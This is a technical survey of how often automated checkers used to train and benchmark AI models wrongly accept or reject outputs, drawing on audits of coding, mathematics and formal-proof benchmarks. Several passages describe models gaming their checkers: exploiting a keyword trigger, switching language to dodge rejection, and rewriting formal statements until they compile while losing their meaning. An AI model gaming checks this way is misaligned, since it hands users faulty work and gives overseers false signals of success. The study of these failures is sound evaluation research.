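A checker can be useful for training even when it is too inaccurate for someone who relies on a single output being right. Suppose the checker has c = 0.9 and s = 0.1, and a model whose outputs are right 20% of the time learns to imitate its own accepted outputs exactly. By the formula for trust, 69% of its outputs will be right after one round and 95% after two. Each round multiplies the odds that an output is right by c/s, so the model improves whenever c is greater than s.

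Wilf and colleagues train in roughly this way, using only programs that Verus has accepted. They chose this method because Verus is incomplete, so penalising rejected programs could punish correct ones. Their model, which also practised on problems it had generated, solved 25% of 78 held-out problems at the first attempt, compared with 11% for a model trained the same way without those extra problems. The difference shows that a checker can be useful for training even if it rejects some correct outputs, but it doesn't measure the value of soundness, because both models were trained using Verus.

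Most training does penalise rejected outputs. GRPO, a common method, scores a group of answers to the same question, reinforces those that score above the group's average and suppresses the rest. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how it behaves when the checker errs at random. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, then

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ(p) is the standard deviation of the verdicts, and J = c − s. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, provided the model gets some answers right to begin with. When J is zero, nothing improves, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow training down without changing where it ends, as long as J stays positive. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

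In their equation, which error is worse depends on how many answers are right, because σ depends on how many the checker accepts. A strict checker that accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same J, 0.3, as a lenient checker that accepts 90% and 60%. When 80% of answers are wrong, σ is about 0.37 for the strict checker and 0.47 for the lenient one, so training with the strict checker is nearly 30% faster. When 80% of answers are right, the two σ values swap and the lenient checker is faster by the same margin. False rejections slow training even more towards the end. Without them, the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with them only in proportion to 1/t, so a hundredfold reduction in errors takes about 100 times as much training instead of 10.

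*Checking the Checkers* reports this work's experiments on code, which fit the early stage. At J = 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when the checker's errors were mostly false rejections, 14.6 when they were mostly false acceptances, and 20.8 when it was trained with a clean checker. Most answers were still wrong at that point, and the equation predicts that a strict checker works better when they are. But the first two scores were much closer to each other than either was to the clean checker's score.

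Other experiments give mixed support to the claim that random errors only slow training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that scored 72% on a mathematics test after developers flipped the verdicts on 40% of its training questions, and 76% without flips. A model from another family collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from where it started, and with that penalty random errors can lower the final score however long training lasts.

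Developers who know c and s can correct for random errors. Right outputs earn an average reward of c and wrong ones s, so Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract s from each reward and divide by c − s in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.1, an accepted output earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125, which average to 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones. When c and s are close, the corrected rewards become very large and make training unstable. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second correction that needs only the rate of false rejections, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected answers.

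Both corrections assume that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. They no longer hold when a model can find out which wrong answers pass. Suppose a checker accepts anything that contains a certain word, and 1% of wrong answers contain it. Then s is 0.01 and J can be 0.99. As training reinforces the word, more wrong answers contain it, so s rises towards 1 and J falls towards zero. *Checking the Checkers* describes a controlled experiment in which training with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

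Systematic false rejections are usually less destructive, because they withhold reward from right answers but don't reward wrong ones. They can still stop progress if they cover a whole subject. Models also get around them, for example by answering in Chinese when the checker rejects English.

Consistent false acceptance does not always lead to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with real test suites that accept some wrong programs. The share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow in any of the three model families, as Rad and colleagues would predict for a positive J. Their theory also predicts that this share will die out, but it shrank in only one family and stayed flat in the other two. Nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a developer could have identified before training.

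False acceptances therefore do the most harm when a model can learn to produce them at will. When errors are random, the difference is modest and depends on whether most answers are still wrong. As a result, some researchers recommend that developers aim for precision, the chance that an accepted output is right, while others recommend a high J. The two can differ widely. If only 1% of outputs are right, a checker with c = 0.9 and s = 0.1 has a J of 0.8, yet only 8% of the outputs it accepts are right, so a person who needed one right answer would probably get a wrong one. A model that repeatedly imitated the accepted outputs would still improve from 1% right to 8%, then 45%, then 88%.

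## Audits: error rates of checkers in use

These calculations take as given c, the share of right outputs that a checker accepts, and s, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Measuring c and s for a checker in use requires outputs whose correctness is known independently of that checker. An auditor can construct such outputs or ask people to re-judge outputs that the checker has already judged. Many published audits are of AI benchmarks, whose checkers are often public and on which developers compete for high scores.

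### Outputs with planted faults

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes checkers automatically. To grade it, they first had to find out which official checkers they could trust. They claim that neither a checker's source code nor leaderboard scores can show this.

In one of their audits, a language model read the checking programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, about 43,000 lines, and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute them, with any doubt counting as a refutation, and 158 remained. The researchers built outputs to test 70 of these and ran the real checkers on them. The predicted error occurred in 36 cases and did not occur in two. The other 32 gave no usable result, nearly always because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' set-up. Reading the code therefore finds real defects, but it also produces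 many reports of behaviour that is intended or harmless, and only running the checker shows which reports are correct.

Their main method starts from outputs instead. In τ²-bench, an AI agent serves customers of an airline or a bank and changes records in a database. Suppose a task requires the agent to cancel one booking and make another. Zhang and colleagues would build four kinds of output:

- The reference solution, which does both and must pass.
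- An empty run, which does nothing and must fail.
- Near misses, which leave out a step or get one detail slightly wrong, and must fail.
- Equivalents, which add something harmless, such as looking up an extra record, and must pass.

Auditors delete checks from the checker one at a time to see whether the verdict on any of their constructed outputs changes. If none changes, the outputs don't adequately test that check. Whenever a verdict differs from the expected one, a person decides whether the checker or the constructed output is wrong.

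Checking whether altered outputs are actually wrong can greatly change the measured error rate. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the researchers cut short the reference scripts or corrupted their results, which gave 133 altered outputs. The official tests accepted 44, but 34 of those still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a printed message. If all 89 rejected outputs were wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong outputs, or about 10%, compared with a third if every altered output is counted as wrong. Nobody re-examined the 89, so any correct outputs among them would have gone unnoticed.

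The table gives the defects that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by running outputs through five of the six official checkers they audited.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near miss; 23 others give full marks for doing nothing | None found |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed | Not tested |
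| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 40 tasks accept a number that is 6% off, where the limit is 5% | 47 tasks reject a correct paraphrase; 100 reject a number that is 4% off |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a faulty output | Not tested |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 tasks accept a faulty output | Not tested |

The sixth is Agents' Last Exam, where 27 of the 82 tasks had a confirmed defect that could pass wrong work or fail correct work. One of its checkers gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer", because it compares only totals. Another looks for five patterns in the text of an analysis script, so it passes a script whose survival times are random numbers.

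Zhang and colleagues conclude that official checkers are mostly too lenient. Their table supports this less than it seems to, because in three of its five rows every altered output was meant to be wrong, so only false acceptances could appear. When a reference solution failed, the researchers blamed their own set-up and dropped the task, which removed half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. Agents' Last Exam is better evidence because the model reading the code could report either kind of error. Of the 158 suspected problems that remained, 91 involved leniency and 29 involved strictness.

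Unlike the rest, MCP-Atlas uses a language model to check answers against a list of facts. This checker made more false rejections than false acceptances on these tests, and on 72 tasks it gave different verdicts when run twice on the same input.

Checkers written by language models tend to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas rejected 97% of empty runs and 89% of altered outputs that were wrong, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Some other automatically written checkers failed because they required an exact answer that their writers had guessed without seeing the reference solution.

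### Code: how auditors chose the tasks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The producer reads a description of the problem and writes a repair, and the checker runs tests that came with the original programmers' repair. Zhang and colleagues ran their procedure on 140 of these tasks, and 138 passed. The tests accepted the original repair every time, and rejected an empty repair and a version of the original with a line missing. Because all these outputs derive from the original repair, none could expose a test that rejects other ways of solving the problem.

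OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that looked for tests that reject correct repairs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original repair. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a repair without that function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One original repair fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. Both kinds of test can reject a repair that does what the description asks. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults, so the share of tasks whose tests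 clearly reject correct repairs is closer to 54% than to the 59.4% in OpenAI's summary.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks whose tests reject correct repairs are very likely to end up in such a sample, so the 59.4% figure does not estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because the tests for the other 362 may also reject some correct repairs. The selection also makes false acceptances hard to find, because tasks whose tests accept wrong repairs are easier to pass and so less likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate study that found tests accepting wrong repairs in 26 of the 500 tasks.

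All 500 tasks had already passed an expert review in 2024, in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, three to a task. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the review discarded 68.3% for any reason. At least some of the remaining faults evidently became visible only after models had repeatedly failed the same tests.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the tasks and models' attempts at them and flagged 286. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about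 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so both counts could be too low.

The agents judged that the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark was tests that miss part of the requested feature and so accept incomplete repairs. The engineers put this share at 9.4%. Excluding these cases, the agents found faults in 23.3% of the benchmark and the engineers in 24.7%, so the two reviews disagreed mostly about false acceptances. These are harder to notice than false rejections, because a wrong repair that passes looks like any other success, while a false rejection leaves a failed attempt for a reviewer to look into.

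OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so an outside estimate is useful. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person audits the whole set and estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's totals, excluding the lenient tests, fall at the top of that range.

Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. By the engineers' count, 24.7% of the public tasks had faults other than lenient tests. If all of those were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, but the best models passed 80.3%. Some solutions must happen to match what the tests require, or the model remembers the original repair. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model recalled in its reasoning release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests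 required but the task description omitted.

These audits therefore count faulty tasks, not outputs, so nobody can work out c or s from them. They also don't measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a repair that passes.

### Mathematics: wrong keys and wrong comparisons

A checker for mathematical answers can fail because its answer key is wrong or because it compares answers with the key incorrectly. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, mainly had the first problem, since models submit answers as small programs that return an exact value. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the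 problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 in June, a total of 42%.

Epoch audited its own benchmark, which OpenAI funded. Epoch does not say how many of the errors were false rejections and how many were false acceptances. A wrong answer key causes both, because it rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong one. But a model is unlikely to give that wrong answer, so most of the wrong verdicts were probably false rejections. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction while the rankings barely changed, which is consistent with this.

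Other answer keys have similar problems. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. Its experts found that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. Such a conflict is weaker evidence of an error than a corrected calculation, because the published evidence can also be wrong.

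A checker can misjudge an answer even when the key is correct. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o decide whether each matched the key. On 1,000 of them, people's judgements agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's. The researchers then used one strong model's answers to test three popular checkers that compare answers by fixed rules. Over 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set. Fixed rules can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or the angle 0.5π with 90°.

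*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes a checker that rejected the correct answer 1/4 because the answer and the key used different typesetting commands for the fraction. Acceptance rates depend on how developers configure the rules. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The same audit found that one checker wrongly accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

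Using a language model to compare answers avoids many of these false rejections but can introduce false acceptances. Cai and colleagues tested both kinds of checker on 500 answers to standard competition problems. The rule-based checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances. In one case, it rejected 0.028672 where the key had the equivalent 448/15625. The language model made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances, including one for a response with empty answer boxes.

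Cai and colleagues report that the model wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6% of all 500 answers. These figures understate both error rates, because wrong rejections should be divided by the number of right answers and wrong acceptances by the number of wrong answers. If 205 of the answers were right, the model rejected 40% of the right answers and accepted 57% of the wrong ones, so c is 0.60 and s is 0.57. Any other number of right answers makes the gap smaller or reverses it. J, or c − s, was therefore at most about 0.04, and the verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer was right.

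Other language models do far better at similar work. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests one that sees the answer key and follows strict instructions, such as rejecting blank and incomplete answers. It made no errors on 200 constructed answers to multiple-choice science questions. On 159 answers to competition mathematics, it made two false acceptances and no false rejections. The science answers were easy to check because each was an option's letter, an option's text or blank. Only 120 of the science answers were wrong, so zero errors is compatible with a false-acceptance rate of up to about 2.5%.

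Language models can also be too strict as checkers. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a model trained to score mathematics that accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

Some audits compare two checkers with each other, which takes less work but shows less. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) had a strict rule-based checker and a small language model grade the same 400 responses. The language model accepted 59 responses that the rule-based checker rejected, and they agreed on the rest. The paper treats 59 as the maximum number of false acceptances by the language model. That holds only if the two never accepted the same wrong answer, since such an error would produce no disagreement. Some of the 59 may also have been correct answers in an unusual form.

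Developers can combine rule-based checkers with language models. Huang and colleagues applied the rules first and used a language model to check only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised the share of right answers accepted by about three percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still right. The benefit of using a language model depends on the form of the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that the choice of checker made little difference to training when most answers were numbers, but a large difference when they were complex expressions.

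### Formal proof: the kernel and the statement

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program for writing formal proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small component, checks each step of every proof against the rules of the logic. Kernels are probably as close to fully sound as any checker in regular use, but people still find bugs in them. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on average, one critical bug a year had been found in Coq. In one case, a component that speeds up calculations confused the cases of data types that had more than about 250 of them. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. In 2015, Kunčar and Popescu showed that Isabelle had accepted circular sets of definitions, which also led to a contradiction.

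A count of one bug a year doesn't show how often a checker accepts a false proof, because a false acceptance happens only if a proof uses the bug. Someone writing an honest proof by hand would rarely need a data type with hundreds of cases, so false acceptances of ordinary proofs are likely to be very rare. In the worst case, though, a producer that knows about the bug can prove anything until somebody repairs it. Wilf and colleagues call the verdicts of Verus a guarantee, but they assume that Verus is sound and do not test this.

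Errors in the formal statement are easier to find. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five benchmarks for formal proof that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of the defect. Some statements were vacuous. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both above 5 and below 3 is true, because no such numbers exist. The kernel is right to accept a proof of such a claim, but this is a false acceptance if the task was to solve the original problem. Other statements were impossible to prove as written, so no solution could pass. More can go wrong when software also translates the answer into a formal statement before proving it. In one such system, only 84.5% of the accepted answers were right.

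### Error rates change with the producer

Audits test checkers on outputs that already exist or that the auditor thought of, and a different producer can make different mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more right answers when stronger models wrote the answers. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated and can be written correctly in more ways. *Checking the Checkers* reports the same pattern for a checker that works without an answer key. That checker rejected 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

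Its false acceptances increased too. It caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, even though neither model was choosing answers because they would pass. The stronger model's mistakes were presumably more plausible. An audit with the weak model's answers would have put s at 0.32, but it was 0.83 for the stronger model.

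## Comparisons with fuller assessment: coverage of what matters

A sound checker can still pass useless work. If a sorting specification requires only that the returned list be in order, the checker correctly passes a program that always returns an empty list.

Adding "and contains the same elements" rules that program out, but many programs that nobody would want still meet the specification. One tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one that is in order. It eventually sorts any list, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion a second it could take 77 years. Another reserves a slot in memory for every whole number up to the largest in the list, which is fine for exam marks but takes a trillion slots for a list containing only 3 and 1,000,000,000,000. A third is fast and compact, but its author has left and no colleague understands the code well enough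 to change it.

### Two ways for an accepted output to fail

Let v be the share of accepted outputs that violate the specification, and let g be the share of the other accepted outputs that miss the goal. If every violation counts as a failure, the total failure rate of accepted outputs is

F = v + (1 − v)g

Only v measures soundness errors, while g measures the gap in coverage. With v at 1% and g at 20%, F is 20.8%, and a perfectly sound checker would only lower it to 20%.

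Soundness errors in a proof checker and mistakes in the formal statement need different fixes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a soundness error that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A patch to Lean fixed the bug, but no patch would have helped if the formal statement had been about a different equation.

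A checker's own verdicts contain no information about g. To estimate it, someone has to assess outputs the checker accepted against more of the goal, much as a medical researcher might follow patients to see whether they have strokes instead of only measuring their blood pressure.

### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) is a small comparison of this kind. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts to judge whether each was mergeable, meaning the project could add it to its code without substantial further work.

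Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, but none of the four was mergeable. One got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had problems such as bad formatting. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original programmers took to do the tasks from scratch. With only four attempts, though, there would be about a one in 16 chance of finding none mergeable even if half of all test-passing attempts were. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code.

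METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) written by five AI models. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, which covered 95 tasks, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know who or what had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

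METR divides the AI models' merge rates by 68%, which it treats as the score of a good patch. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. Suppose they accept 34% of a model's patches, which the adjustment divides by 0.68 to get 50% mergeable. If they also accept 10% of unmergeable patches by mistake, only 41% are mergeable, because (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.41. METR may also miss some mergeable patches, because it counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, and OpenAI points out that tests written for one specific change can be too strict. This probably matters less, since the maintainers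 reviewed 31 failed patches and found a valid one for only one of 27 tasks.

How much of the difference is a coverage gap depends on what counts as the specification. If the specification is the task description, a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem is a false acceptance, while one that solves it in unreadable code reveals a coverage gap. The maintainers rejected patches for both reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more patches with core faults that the tests missed. By Claude Opus 4, many failures involved only poor code quality. If the tests themselves are the specification, all of these rejections are coverage gaps. F, the measure that matters to a user of the code, is the same under either definition.

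METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after a review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. METR's data contain weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but that evidence disappears when only the leading model at each date is included.

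### Formal statements that say something else

Tests for a patch at least come from programmers who understood the problem, but when a language model translates a theorem from English into Lean, the model writes the specification itself. Lean can confirm that the translation compiles, and is therefore a well-formed statement, but not that it has the same meaning as the English.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" (the numbers from 0 to 1 are an example of a compact set). The first is faithful. The second omits the condition that the set isn't empty. The empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum, so this version is false and nobody can prove it. The third reverses the order of "there is a point" and "for every point". It says only that for every point there is some point where the function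 is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two can be the same point. A valid proof of this version would not show that the function attains its maximum.

The English sentence doesn't mention empty sets either. The first translation matches what a mathematician means by the sentence, but a word-by-word comparison would have favoured the second.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Two language models graded every translation that compiled, and a translation was accepted if both gave it at least 9 out of 10. For every system, the share of translations that compiled was higher than the share accepted, by between 1.3 and 29.5 percentage points.

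An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and test its drafts, had the largest gap. It produced 198 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 131. Three human reviewers looked at the other 67, and a majority found 54 of them unfaithful. An expert also found 3 errors among 70 accepted translations, which suggests about 6 among all 131. So roughly 60 of the 198, or 30%, were unfaithful, which is a large g for a check that makes almost no mistakes about what it does check.

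Much of the gap came from letting the agent see the compiler's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages and the chance to revise, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127, nearly three times as many. But the share of compiling translations that the judges rejected also rose, from 17% to 37%. An agent that keeps revising a statement can make it compile by changing what it means. With this feedback, 83% of runs that took one or two steps produced an accepted translation, compared with 12% of runs that took 19 to 24, though harder statements presumably also take more steps.

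*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that helps students with written proofs by translating their steps into Lean. Experts judged the system unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices no longer had compatible sizes. This stopped the translation from compiling, so the system corrected the slip. Lean then checked a step the student hadn't written, so the check couldn't catch the mistake the student needed to hear about.

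Newer models seem to make far fewer of these errors. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, produced translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% from each. Two AI reviewers attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to the translator and most of the others to the judge. Lean proofs also showed that nine pairs of translations with different verdicts were equivalent. These results are encouraging but incomplete, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5.

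### What proofs about software leave out

Researchers have looked for the same gap in verified software for longer. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. After more than eight months of searching, the researchers had found 16 bugs:

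| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified layer between the proven code and the network or disk | 11 | Coverage gap |
| Specification | 2 | Coverage gap |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two soundness errors; one that stopped the prover from running |
| The protocols, which the proofs were mainly about | 0 | – |

In the unverified layer, one system deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. One of the soundness errors was in a script that ran the prover. If the prover crashed, the script reported that the program had passed.

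The specification bugs did no damage in the existing code, but they would have allowed damaging code to pass verification. The specification for a system called IronFleet didn't require each request to take effect only once. If a network delivers "add 1 to the counter" twice, a user probably wants the counter to go up by one. IronFleet's code handled this correctly. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this handling, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include this property.

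Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is a success for proof. Four similar systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year, though the totals aren't comparable because the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users.

A more recent test had a similar result. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent tested it on over 105 million malformed and random inputs. The test found no memory faults in the program's own code, but it did find two other bugs. One was in the runtime, the software underneath every compiled Lean program. The other was in lean-zip's archive-reading code, which no proof covered.

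One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data below a gigabyte gives back the original. By itself, this theorem would also hold for a program that leaves every file unchanged, because it rules out data loss but doesn't require compression to make files smaller.

Users can easily read "verified" as a claim about the whole product. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in code that had no proofs. One caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen, the firm behind one of the libraries, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it hasn't verified all the code yet. On the critic's account, the problems go beyond coverage. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, lists soundness errors (false proofs and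 unsound axioms) alongside unverified wrappers and wrong specifications.

### Is it only a matter of writing a better specification?

More careful specifications could have closed many of these gaps. The requirement "contains the same elements" took only four words to add. IronFleet's developers could have required that each request take effect once, and a theorem could bound the size of a compressed file or the number of comparisons in a sort.

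The reply works best when the specification is short and the work is long. Anthropic has announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that, according to Trail of Bits, runs to 13 million lines. A reader who trusts Lean needs to read only the theorem's statement, which fits on one line.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original, and people are not very good at this. In *Beyond Compilation*, one textbook statement says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks like a direct translation, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On the 69 human-labelled translations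 that had been rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed 70–75% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance. Two translations that the majority considered faithful contained errors that were later confirmed in Lean. These were difficult cases, and the reviewers agreed more often on a random sample, but each case was only a single textbook theorem.

The matrix example also shows that a one-line statement can take a long time to review, because its meaning depends on definitions stored elsewhere. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) instructs raters to read the definitions a statement uses whenever these could affect the comparison. For a reviewer, the relevant length therefore includes everything the statement relies on.

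For software, the specification also grows, since each feature brings its own requirements and some of these interact. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs probably don't interact, so this is a theoretical worst case, but it is one way the work of reviewing could grow faster than the text. Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that length isn't the main obstacle. The parts where they found bugs, including the specifications, were typically a few hundred lines long, which a careful person can read in a day or two. The readers had still missed things, and the researchers say it wasn't obvious to them at first that IronFleet's specification lacked the once-only rule.

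Fonseca and colleagues also found a way to test a specification without relying on a person to read it. Their tool makes random changes that disable parts of a program and then runs the verifier. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. For three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing rule. This worked only because IronFleet's programmers had written code to handle repeated requests. If they had forgotten about repeated requests, the tool would have had nothing to disable, and the program would still have matched its specification.

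Nobody knows how to specify some goals formally. A specification can limit a sorting program's running time and memory, but there is no accepted formula for code that a colleague can follow. A project could add "a maintainer finds this readable" to its specification, but the checker would then be a maintainer. A maintainer covers far more of the goal than a test suite does, but takes longer, costs more, and may well disagree with the next maintainer. For example, METR's maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches, even though their projects had already merged all 47.

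## Experiments with optimized outputs: worst-case soundness

METR's maintainers reviewed patches from models that had one attempt at each task and no feedback. A checker faces a harder test when the producer can try hundreds of times, keep whatever passes, or train on the checker's verdicts.

### Average and maximum error

The false-acceptance rate s is an average over the wrong outputs that some producer normally makes. The maximum is the chance that the checker accepts whichever wrong output is most likely to get through:

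s_max = the largest value of Pr[V(x, y) = 1] over all wrong outputs y

Only s depends on the producer. If the checker is deterministic, s_max is either 0 or 1, because a wrong output that passes once will pass every time. The three unit tests for sorting have an s_max of 1 because the list-reversing program always passes them, even if programmers rarely write it.

Repeated attempts move a producer towards the maximum. Suppose 1% of a producer's independent attempts are wrong but accepted. The chance that 500 attempts include at least one of these is

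1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

Whether this matters depends on which accepted output the user gets. Suppose another 30% of attempts are right and accepted. A user who takes the first accepted output gets a wrong one about 3% of the time (1 in 31), however many attempts the producer is allowed. But if the user wants the fastest accepted program from 500 attempts, and the wrong programs are fastest because they skip some of the work, the user gets a wrong one 99.3% of the time. If the producer can't do the task at all, every accepted output is wrong, and extra attempts only make it more likely that a wrong output is accepted.

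A bound on s_max covers all these cases, because the probability of a false acceptance in n attempts is at most n × s_max. The weakest bound among the interactive proofs in Merlin-Bench was e⁻¹⁶. With that bound, the chance of a false acceptance over 500 attempts, each with fresh random numbers, is at most about 1 in 18,000, even for a prover with unlimited computing power.

### Is checking easier than making?

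Optimists about delegating work often argue that checking it is easier than doing it. Sudokus fit this claim, but they belong to NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Sceptics point to programs that halt. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do, but Turing proved that no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts.

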